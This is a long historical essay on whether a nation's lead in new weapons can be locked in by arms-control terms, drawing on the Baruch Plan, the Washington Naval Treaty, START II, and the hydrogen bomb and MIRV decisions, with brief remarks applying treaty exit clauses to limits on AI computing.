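Espionage explains only part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the bomb project, gave the Soviet Union details of the design, and the first Soviet device closely followed the American plutonium bomb. Historians usually credit the spies with saving a year or two. Without them the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before the CIA's most likely date. The American government also helped openly by publishing the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had supported publication to justify the project's cost and to set limits on what people could say in public about atomic energy. He wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union.

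American leaders also misjudged the size of their own arsenal. Most of the people who had to plan around the stockpile did not know how large it was, because the number was secret. In January 1946 one group of war planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman once told his cabinet that he did not know the number either, according to minutes in the Truman Library, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947.

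### Churchill's argument, and why no ultimatum came

By 1948 the talks continued in name only, and some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, made this argument in a speech at Llandudno in October, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. He asked his audience to look at how the Soviet Union was behaving without the bomb and to imagine how it would behave with one. He argued that the West was far more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its "just demands" while it alone had atomic weapons.

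Churchill and Stimson both thought the lead was worth most if the West acted early. Stimson wanted to give up some of it in exchange for a partnership, whereas Churchill wanted to use it as a threat. He was blunter in private, telling the American ambassador in London in April 1948 that the West should warn the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or see its cities razed.

Others held similar views. Several American generals favoured striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. In 1949 George Eliot, an American military analyst, proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

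Washington never sent the Soviet Union an ultimatum. Zaidi and Dafoe discuss the likely reasons, the most practical being that the United States could not have been confident of carrying out the threat. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, with too few crews and aircraft ready to deliver them. It did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. The Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response, and the war would have killed millions of people, many in countries the United States was trying to protect. The American public wanted its soldiers home, and many officials felt that an unprovoked attack went against what the country stood for.

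Complacency also lowered the danger of a preventive war. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until the mid-1950s saw no emergency, and many believed that alliances and economic aid would contain the Soviet Union in the meantime. According to the earlier theory, a leader is most dangerous when it expects to lose its advantage suddenly. The Americans did lose theirs suddenly, but they had not expected to.

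Churchill's argument also assumed that the United States would lose its advantage when it lost its monopoly. The blockade gives some reason to doubt this, because Stalin started it while only the United States had the bomb. American striking power was only beginning to grow. The stockpile passed 100 bombs in 1949 and 10,000 within another decade, and it came to include the hydrogen bomb. The United States had far more to threaten with in 1955 than in 1948, although by then the Soviet Union could have hit back.

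### Why the talks failed

The United Nations commission approved the main points of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention amounted to a refusal. Token debate continued into 1948.

Many critics have blamed the American terms for the failure of the talks. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets first, and the United States could then have walked away having lost very little. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had largely given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly so that Moscow would take the blame. If the American terms were the problem, the softer Acheson-Lilienthal terms might have done better, but the United States never formally offered them, so nobody knows. Even under those terms, the United States would have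 handed over its bombs last.

The Soviet terms were no easier to accept, and historians doubt that Moscow expected Washington to accept them. There is also good evidence that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He ordered a crash programme under Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum. He does not seem to have feared an arms race much, and thought he could catch up or make do with a larger army. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a Soviet bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

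Soviet papers released since then partly support this. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a guide to the documents, concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In November 1946 Molotov did suggest adding an international control body, set up through the Security Council, to the Soviet proposal. This could have been the start of a concession or a response to bad publicity. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, most of the papers come from Stalin's own files and cover the last three months of 1946. They therefore cannot show how he would have received a different offer a year earlier.

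A government that has decided to build a bomb may also still accept a bargain. Governments have cancelled expensive programmes when offered enough. But Stalin wanted to be the equal of the United States, and the only offers that would have made him so immediately were American disarmament or a Soviet bomb. If his order of August 1945 ruled out a bargain, even Stimson's proposal came too late. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt in 1944 to tell Moscow about the project before the bomb existed, when the United States had less to give up, but Roosevelt came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

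Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks would probably have failed even with clearer thinking and better negotiators. They stress that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Stalin a threat to his security and perhaps to his regime. They acknowledge that this is one case, and that much more is known about the American side than the Soviet. They think a deal might have needed a different leader in Moscow, less conflict over Europe, or two sides with equal atomic and conventional forces, since equal rivals can more easily find terms that treat them alike.

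By January 1952 both countries had the bomb, though their arsenals were far from equal, and the Soviet Union had stopped insisting that prohibition come first. According to a US government chronology published by ICAAD, an advocacy group, it proposed that the ban and strict international control take effect simultaneously. In principle this settled who had to go first, but Moscow also wanted to bar the control body from interfering in any country's domestic affairs, and the two sides still could not agree.

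## How long terms won from strength last

Two American negotiations offer evidence on whether terms that a leader wins from strength outlast that strength, because unlike the atomic talks, they produced treaties. In 1922 the United States signed naval limits with Britain, Japan, France and Italy that held until the end of 1936. In January 1993 it signed START II, a nuclear arms treaty, with a Russia whose economy was collapsing. Russia renounced that treaty nine years later, before it had taken effect.

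### Hughes offers to scrap American ships

In 1921 Britain still had the largest navy in the world, and the American lead was in unfinished ships. Under a programme begun in 1916, the United States was building ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. It had completed only one of these sixteen capital ships, though some of the others were more than 60 per cent complete, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. It also had the industry and money to keep building, while Britain owed large war debts and Japan was spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy.

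Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the naval conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how the delegates expected polite generalities and were stunned to hear a detailed plan. Hughes named the ships each navy would give up and proposed that nobody start building another capital ship for at least ten years. The table summarises the cuts that Harding and Hughes (1921) set out in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

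| Navy | New ships to stop or cancel | Older ships to scrap | Tons given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 15 | 10 | 448,928 |

Japan's tonnage leaves out eight ships that Japan had planned but not begun. The United States offered to give up the most, including fifteen new ships on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

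All three navies would make their cuts at the same time. Under the final treaty, they had six months to make most of the condemned ships unfit for war and another year to finish disposing of them. Battleships are hard to hide, so no government had to admit inspectors before it got anything in return. The atomic negotiators of 1946 could rely on neither simultaneous cuts nor weapons that were hard to hide.

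The United States gave up less than it appeared to, because Congress was increasingly reluctant to pay for the new ships. If Congress had cut off the money, the United States would have lost the ships and received nothing in return. A lead in unfinished ships is worth most while rivals still believe the leader will finish them. The National Interest credits the agreement partly to the timing of the American invitation.

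### What the codebreakers learned

Hughes's plan allowed Japan six tons of capital ships for every ten American tons, and Japan wanted seven. Under the limits in the final treaty, the difference came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships allowed. Japanese planners thought it mattered a great deal because they assumed an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet to win. At ten to seven, the American fleet would have been 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, but at ten to six it would be 67 per cent stronger.

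The Americans knew Japan's fallback position because they were reading its telegrams. Herbert Yardley ran a secret codebreaking office in New York, which he later called the American Black Chamber. On 28 November Tokyo told its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, that it wanted to avoid a clash with Britain and especially the United States. If pressed, he could accept a ratio of ten to six, but he was to seek a guarantee about Pacific bases in return. Yardley's office decoded the message on 2 December, and Japan accepted the ratio about a week later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*.

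Hughes had proposed figures based on a ten-to-six ratio more than two weeks before Tokyo sent the telegram that sounds decisive in Yardley's account. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, argues that the decoded messages mostly confirmed decisions Hughes had already made. Messages from the previous summer had suggested that Japan would compromise, and Hughes hardly changed his plan during the talks. Yardley's office produced nearly 5,000 messages, by the count in the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, but they could be up to two weeks old when Hughes saw them.

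Without the codebreakers, Hughes might have compromised on a ratio of ten to six and a half. That would have given Japan another 26,250 tons, less than one large battleship, so the decoded telegram helped the United States only a little.

Learning a rival's lowest acceptable terms can also make an agreement less stable. If the leader holds out for those terms, the follower barely prefers the deal to no deal, so a small change in its prospects or government may make it want to leave. In 1931 Yardley published the story in a book, and Japanese opponents of the treaty could read that Washington had known how far their government would go.

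### What each side got

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). This set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three largest navies. The same ratio applied to aircraft carriers, with 135,000 tons for the United States and 81,000 for Japan.

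Japan won two changes to the American plan. It kept the Mutsu, its newest battleship, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap, and gave up an older ship instead. To balance this, the United States finished two more of its new battleships and Britain got permission to build two.

The other, more important change was that the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Formosa (now Taiwan) and several Japanese island groups, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Without a strong base west of Hawaii, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan even with five ships to Japan's three. The National Interest concludes that this trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific.

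The United States had again given up something that Congress might never have paid for. In 1939, more than two years after the ban expired, the House of Representatives still voted against improving the harbour at Guam.

### From battleships to cruisers

Battleship building almost stopped. Hughes had proposed that the three largest navies stop building or cancel 34 new ships, and the treaty spared only the Mutsu and the two American battleships. Britain built its two new battleships in the 1920s, and none of the three countries started another until 1937. Some of this would probably have happened without a treaty, because all three governments were short of money after the war.

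Competition moved to cruisers. Hughes had proposed limiting cruisers and destroyers together to 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 tons for Japan, with a separate limit on submarines. The conference dropped these limits because France would not accept a low one on submarines, and Britain would not then restrict the ships it needed to hunt them. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but let each navy build as many as it liked. Navies were soon building cruisers up to these size and gun limits. Japanese admirals thought of the heaviest ones as almost capital ships, which could partly make up for their smaller battle fleet.

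Japan, Britain and the United States failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930. They also put off building replacement battleships until after 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. The treaty limited it to about 60 per cent, but the Americans agreed to build slowly enough to keep Japan near 70 per cent for several years. Japan also got equality in submarines.

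The 1922 treaty left another opening by letting each navy convert two condemned capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, which Hughes had wanted scrapped. Both carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

### Japan gives notice

By 1934 Japan had conquered Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and naval officers who had always hated the ratio had gained control of naval policy. In November Hirosi Saito, the ambassador in Washington, said in a speech that Japan wanted a common upper limit for all navies, according to the Press Association's *No Ratios*.

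On 29 December Saito gave formal notice that Japan would end the treaty, in a single sentence reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935). He explained in a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. He denied that Japan wanted a larger navy and said it hoped for a new and fairer treaty.

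In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) replied that countries were entitled to equal security but not to equal armaments, because their defensive needs differed. He had a point, since the United States had coasts on two oceans and Britain had an empire to protect, but the argument also suited the side with the larger share. In private, American diplomats accepted that Japan was acting legally. In a telegram, the U.S. Department of State identified Japan's illegal act as its earlier violation of the Nine-Power Treaty, in which it had promised to respect China's independence.

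Japan had not overtaken the United States when it left the treaty. It had built close to its limits while the Americans had fallen well short of theirs, so the gap between the fleets was narrower than the agreed ratio of ten to six. But American industry was still many times larger than Japan's. Katō had accepted the ratio in 1922 partly because he thought Japan could not win a building race and the treaty limited the Americans too. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70 per cent, which suggests he was right.

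The theory of commitment problems predicts that a follower will reopen a bargain once it can do better without it. But Japan left the naval treaties when it was likely to do worse without them, although the officers in charge believed otherwise. The biggest change since 1922 was in who made naval policy in Tokyo and what they wanted.

### START II and Russia's land missiles

START II also favoured the United States, though less openly. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed it on 3 January 1993, about a year after the Soviet Union broke up. It set the same limit for both countries, which would each cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500. But it also banned land-based intercontinental missiles with more than one warhead, which were Russia's main strength. Submarine missiles, where the United States was stronger, could still carry several warheads each,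 and each side could keep up to 1,750 warheads on them, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*.

One good reason for the ban had nothing to do with American advantage. A silo-based missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two warheads of its own. In a crisis, the missile's owner might fire it early to avoid losing it. Bush had called such weapons the most destabilising of all.

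The ban would still have been much more expensive for Russia. Replacing fifty missiles that carry ten warheads each would take 500 single-warhead missiles. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, reports that Russia had long complained about this. To keep level with the United States, Russia would have had to scrap existing missiles and build many new ones it could hardly afford.

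The US Senate approved the treaty in January 1996. In 1997 the two governments extended the deadline for the cuts from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. Russia's parliament repeatedly put off its vote, partly in protest at the American bombing of Iraq in December 1998 and NATO's war over Kosovo the next year. It approved the treaty in April 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), but on condition that the United States also approve the extension and several agreements about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Congress never voted on the whole package.

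By then Russian politicians who disliked START II saw it mainly as a way to save the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. They made American withdrawal from that treaty a ground for abandoning START II. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that START II no longer bound it.

This did not upset the American government much. Three weeks earlier the two countries had signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which limited each to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012 but allowed them to keep land missiles with several warheads. The lower numbers survived because both sides wanted them, but the ban on such missiles did not, and Russia later put multiple warheads on its newer land missiles.

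START II is limited evidence about how long favourable terms last, since it never came into force. Russia was still much weaker than the United States in 2002, so a shift in power does not explain the failure very well. The delay gave Russian politicians years to attach conditions to terms they disliked, and then the United States decided it no longer wanted limits on its missile defences.

### Ikenberry's case for restraint

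The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a dominant state can gain by restraining itself. He compared the settlements after the Napoleonic Wars, the two world wars and the Cold War. In his account, a state that has just won a major war can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or offer them rules that it will also follow. If it offers rules, it gets less at first than it could take, but in return the weaker states cooperate, and they may keep cooperating after its advantage has shrunk.

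Ikenberry's best example is American policy after 1945. Western European governments feared that the United States would dominate or abandon them. NATO and the new economic institutions gave them some influence over American decisions and made it harder for the Americans to leave. Governments, armies and companies then adapted to these institutions, so leaving became more disruptive every year. The Spartan envoys at Pylos had also recommended moderate terms, but they relied mainly on gratitude.

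Losses from leaving could have preserved the deal in the earlier example, where two states divided a prize and the leader got 58 per cent. The deal failed because the follower, once it had caught up, could get 45 per cent by racing instead of the 42 per cent it got under the deal. If leaving also made the follower lose trade and protection worth 4 per cent of the prize a year, racing would be worth only 41 per cent to it. It would then stay in the deal, and the leader would keep its 58 per cent.

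Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, reply that restraint lasts only as long as power supports it. They argue that Western Europe stayed in the American order because it needed protection from the Soviet Union, and that the United States accepted rules when it gave up little by doing so. The end of the ABM Treaty fits this argument. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, when the Soviet Union was a serious rival, and dropped them when Russia could do little to stop it.

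NATO's survival after the Soviet collapse supports Ikenberry. But the United States remained by far the strongest member, so NATO is not yet evidence of what happens to such an order once the leader loses its lead. Ikenberry was also writing mostly about a leader and its allies, and rivals usually have fewer ties to lose. The powers at the Washington conference agreed to end Japan's alliance with Britain, so Japan's leaders had no ally to offend when they considered leaving the naval treaty twelve years later.

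### How treaties provide for their own end

Negotiators can also try to make an agreement last through the rules for ending it. The table, based partly on Finke's survey, compares five treaties.

| Treaty | Term | Notice for leaving | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a member ended it | Two years, no reason needed | Japan gave notice |
| ABM, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months, after "extraordinary events" | The United States left in 2002 |
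| START I, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months, after "extraordinary events" | Expired in 2009 |
| SORT, 2002 | To the end of 2012 | Three months, no reason needed | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with up to five more | Three months, after "extraordinary events" | Russia suspended it in 2023 and it expired in 2026 |

A requirement to cite extraordinary events rarely stops a country from withdrawing from a treaty. Under New START, each country decided for itself whether such events had put its supreme interests at risk, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*.

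A treaty without an expiry date may offer less security than one with a date. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, but either side could leave at six months' notice, so neither could count on more than six months. It lasted thirty years because both governments wanted to keep it. Members of the Washington treaty could suspend its limits during a war but could not otherwise leave before it expired, so in 1922 each could count on nearly fifteen years.

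The disadvantage of a fixed date is that everyone can prepare for it. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits ended. Finke expects AI companies to prepare the same way if they think an agreement to limit AI will not be renewed.

The value of a notice period depends mostly on how it compares with the time a rival needs to respond. A battleship took about four years to build, so when Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, the other powers had about six years before Japan could have a new one in service. Finke applies similar reasoning to a limit on computing power for AI, and recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a major data centre so far took about that long. About 72 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites required longer notice.

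Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could catch up, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. But Japan ended that treaty by using its exit clause, so the treaty's success better supports a long minimum term and a long notice period than leaving out the right to withdraw.

Review conferences give a dissatisfied state an alternative to leaving. The Washington treaty required a conference about eight years after it came into force to consider new technology, and any member could ask for another if its security needs changed. At the London conference of 1930, the terms changed for Japan on cruisers and submarines. A further conference opened in December 1935, but Japan walked out a month later because the others would not accept equality, a disagreement about basic principle that more meetings could do little to resolve.

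A treaty could instead include a ratio that changes on a schedule. Raising Japan's share from 60 to 70 per cent of the American limit over fourteen years would have meant allowing it another 3,750 tons a year. The United States would have given up little, and the increases might have helped moderate Japanese politicians defend the treaty at home. The plan might also have failed, because by 1934 Japan was demanding full equality, or 210,000 tons more than its 60 per cent share. Both sides would have had to agree in 1922 about how their relative power would change, and the American navy would have opposed any plan that promised Japan a larger share.

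### Were fourteen years of limits a success?

The Washington treaty's limits were legally binding for a little over thirteen years, from August 1923 to the end of 1936, and the three largest navies had begun to follow them earlier. The treaty failed to secure lasting peace in the Pacific, since Japan attacked the United States five years after it expired, but it worked much better as an arms limit. It stopped an expensive battleship race, and Japan, the member that most resented it, gave the full two years' notice before leaving, although some of its cruisers secretly exceeded the weight limit.

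The most serious criticism, which Fred Vinson made in Truman's cabinet in 1945, is that the treaty made Americans complacent. But the treaty allowed the United States to build many more cruisers, as Japan did, and Congress chose to save the money instead.

On balance the treaty was a success for the United States, and probably for Japan too. It gave the Americans a favourable ratio in return for giving up ships they might never have finished and bases they might never have built. The treaty is weaker evidence that such terms can outlast a lead, because the United States never lost its industrial advantage. A leader that expects its rival to catch up cannot rely on such an advantage, and has to decide when it signs what it will do before the limits expire. The United States had nearly fifteen years to build up to the limits it had negotiated, but Congress did not authorise the navy to do so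 until March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

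## How diffusion closes a lead

A leader that never trades its lead for limits keeps that lead only until the follower catches up. Twice after the atomic talks failed, the United States was ahead in a new nuclear weapon and could have sought a ban before going further. In 1952 it tested a hydrogen bomb against the advice of its own disarmament panel, and in 1970 it began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The Soviet Union matched the hydrogen bomb in three years and the missiles in about five.

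### The proposal to postpone the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion in forms of hydrogen, and its designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel. Truman ordered work on one in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, but nobody knew how to build it. The early designs needed so much tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, that making each hydrogen bomb might have meant giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs. In March 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb's radiation to compress the fuel, which made the weapon practical and fairly cheap, at least on paper (Galison and Bernstein, *In Any Light*, 1989).

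In the spring of 1952, with the first full-scale test due that autumn, Dean Acheson asked five consultants to study long-term arms control with the Soviet Union. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the panel. The other members were Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, and the heads of Dartmouth College and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Bush suggested a mutual test ban at a meeting on 6 May, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). The United States and the Soviet Union would each promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the other did the same. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect such a large explosion, so Washington would not need to send inspectors to find out whether Moscow had kept its word.

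Participants at the same meeting discussed whether the United States should wait until it was stronger. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning, said that American forces were growing, but so was the Soviet ability to fight an atomic war. Oppenheimer doubted that time was on the American side. Bush thought the American ability to get bombers through to Soviet targets might decline faster than the Soviet ability to reach the United States.

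Joseph Johnson, the head of the Carnegie Endowment, asked about a general "standstill" in armaments. Nitze thought it was hardly practical, because the two sides would have to agree on weapon categories and on what counted as a replacement. A ban on one kind of explosion avoided most of these difficulties.

The panel also recommended postponing the autumn test. It argued that neither country could develop a hydrogen bomb without full-scale tests, and that the United States would be safer if neither did. The sizes of the two arsenals gave some support to the second claim. The United States had about 840 atomic bombs in 1952 and could already have destroyed most large Soviet cities, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 50. Hydrogen bombs would therefore have added more to the Soviet Union's ability to destroy cities than to America's.

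The panel also thought the best chance of a ban would come before anyone had tested. Bush gave his own reasons in 1954, at the hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. He called a test ban "self-policing", since both sides would know at once if anyone broke it. He also objected to holding the test just before a presidential election, because it would leave the next president responsible for a decision he had not made.

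The proposal found no support in Washington. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the bomb and the political power they expected from it. Robert Lovett, the defence secretary, said in October that officials should forget the idea and destroy any papers about it. The State Department saw no necessary connection between the election and the panel's work. It also believed that the United States already had "an unusually favorable position" over the Soviet Union on disarmament, according to *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), in Foreign Relations of the United States. Truman tried to delay the test for a few days to keep it out of the campaign, but his advisers told him that even this would be too wasteful.

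The United States exploded the device, code-named Mike, in the Marshall Islands on 1 November 1952. Its yield was 10.4 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Mike weighed about 80 tons and was the size of a house, so nobody could have used it as a weapon. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that a plane could carry.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. It tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the American Mike test and twenty months after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that a plane could carry.

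### Whether there was a deal to be had in 1952

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States may have missed a chance to prevent this race. An essay in The New York Review of Books made a similar argument about the earlier decision to develop the bomb, noting that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative.

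York's best point is that the United States would have risked little by postponing the Mike test. If the Soviet Union had still gone ahead with its test in August 1953, the Americans would have had the Teller-Ulam design and could probably have tested it within months. Two weeks after Mike, they also exploded the largest pure fission bomb anyone had built. Its yield of about 500 kilotons was higher than that of the 1953 Soviet device, so the United States would not have been behind even if the Soviets had cheated.

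Few officials saw it this way, because many doubted that the United States had a lead. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, wrote a month after Mike that the test did not prove the country had any "lead time". He pointed to Klaus Fuchs's spying, the German physicists the Soviet Union had captured, and the reluctance of many American scientists to work on the bomb. The Soviet test of 1955 indicated that the United States had been ahead, as Galison and Bernstein note, but a government that thinks it may be behind has little reason to propose a halt to its rival.

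In another article, *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989), Barton Bernstein doubted that a deal was available. The Soviet government had ordered its own hydrogen bomb in early 1950, and Stalin was still in power. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who contributed most to that bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken any American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is one man's opinion, and he was not present when they made decisions, but it is consistent with what Stalin did about the atomic bomb.

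The negotiators would also have had to define a hydrogen bomb. The Americans had set off a small fusion reaction in a test in May 1951, and the Soviet bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission. A limit of one megaton on any explosion might have worked better than a ban on fusion. It would have allowed the largest American fission bomb and the 1953 Soviet bomb, and ruled out the Mike test.

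Stalin would probably have refused, but the United States would have lost little by asking. A later offer would have been worth much less to the Soviet Union. In 1952 neither side had tested a hydrogen bomb, so a test ban would have held both at zero. By the spring of 1954 the same ban would have been closer to a freeze on an American lead, because the United States had a proven weapon and the Soviet Union was still eighteen months from one.

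American interest in a ban grew only then. The March 1954 test spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat and caused protests around the world. Eisenhower told his advisers in May that without a moratorium other countries might go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss opposed a halt, and in June Eisenhower reluctantly agreed with them.

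Diffusion seems to have played a smaller part in the Soviet hydrogen bomb than in the atomic bomb. Fuchs left the American project in 1946, five years before it had a design that worked. Fallout from the American Mike test might have contained clues about how strongly the fuel had been compressed. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to test for it, but a chemist poured the sample down the drain by mistake. Soviet weapons scientists later insisted that they worked out the use of radiation for themselves in 1954. But they learned from the American tests that an explosion of many megatons was possible, which may have been the most useful thing to know.

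### Several warheads on one missile

In the late 1960s the United States took the lead in another technology, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. A MIRVed missile carries a small steerable stage that releases its warheads one at a time, each on course for a different target. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs to overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles.

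The United States first flew two MIRVed missiles on 16 August 1968: the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads, and the Poseidon, a submarine missile that usually carried ten. The Soviet Union was testing a large missile with three warheads, but most American analysts came to believe that its warheads could not be aimed separately.

Some senators wanted to halt tests of multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) before the technology spread, and Edward Brooke, a Republican from Massachusetts, campaigned for this. On 9 April 1970, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend the deployment of strategic weapons. But the Air Force had already announced in March that it would deploy the Minuteman III, which carried MIRVs, in June. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) resumed in Vienna on 16 April, and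 each side proposed a ban on MIRVs.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors on the ground | Required | None |

Each side proposed terms that protected its own position. The Americans had flown enough tests to deploy MIRVs within weeks, so a ban on testing would have barely hindered them and would have stopped the Soviet programme before it properly began. They could also have kept making and storing MIRVs. The ban on production that the Soviets proposed would have stopped the United States from building the weapons it had just tested, while Soviet engineers could have continued testing until they caught up. Washington could not have verified that ban without inspectors, whom Moscow would not accept.

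Neither side moved far, and both soon dropped the subject. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service that June and the first Poseidons the following March. In May 1972 the SALT I agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. It left the United States with 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. The American lead in MIRVs meant many more warheads, which helped the Nixon administration accept and defend unequal limits that would otherwise have looked like a defeat.

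The advantage did not last. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and had begun to deploy them by 1975. Its missiles were much larger than the American ones, and the biggest, the SS-18, could lift about seven times as much as a Minuteman III. Its main version carried ten warheads. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 of these missiles with up to 3,080 warheads, enough to aim two at every American silo and keep more than 900 in reserve.

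An innovation can be worth more to the follower than to the state that invented it. Large Soviet missiles had been a clumsy way to deliver one warhead each, but MIRVs made their size an advantage. Once those missiles carried several warheads each, the Soviet lead in launchers that Washington had accepted in 1972 also became more dangerous.

By the late 1970s many American strategists feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all the American missile silos, and the government spent years looking for a safer way to base a new missile. The strategists may have exaggerated the danger. In 1983 a presidential commission under General Brent Scowcroft concluded that the Soviet Union could not destroy the silos, bombers and submarines together, so enough American forces would survive to retaliate.

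Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. The month before, at Vladivostok, the two governments had agreed that each could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, a limit so high that it hardly restrained either side.

### Whether a MIRV ban was within reach

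Kissinger's remark shows that he regretted not having thought harder, but not that he believed Moscow would have agreed. People often quote it, though, as proof that the United States missed a chance.

The main argument that Washington missed a chance to limit MIRVs is that it could have offered to ban testing and deployment without requiring inspectors. No military would rely on MIRVs it had never flown, and American radars and ships could observe Soviet flight tests from outside the country. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought such a ban might be enough, but the Joint Chiefs and others insisted on inspection, knowing that the Soviet Union had always refused it. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had wanted a broad offer to "stop where we are". American delegates recalled a Soviet colleague saying he had hoped for a serious MIRV proposal.

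Dropping the demand for inspectors would have removed only one obstacle. The Soviet Union also wanted to keep testing, for good reason. If both sides had stopped in April 1970 and the agreement had later collapsed, the United States could have quickly deployed a tested weapon, while the Soviet Union would have had years of testing ahead. Moscow had refused a freeze on missiles in 1964, when it was behind. It probably would not have accepted one on MIRVs in 1970 without something in return, such as an American promise to dismantle the MIRVs already built. There is no sign that either government considered such a trade.

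A ban would have been easier to agree on before 16 August 1968, when the United States flew the first MIRVs. President Johnson was about to announce the opening of arms talks that month, but he called the announcement off after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August. When the talks opened in November 1969, the American test programme was well advanced, and the new administration had declined to pause it.

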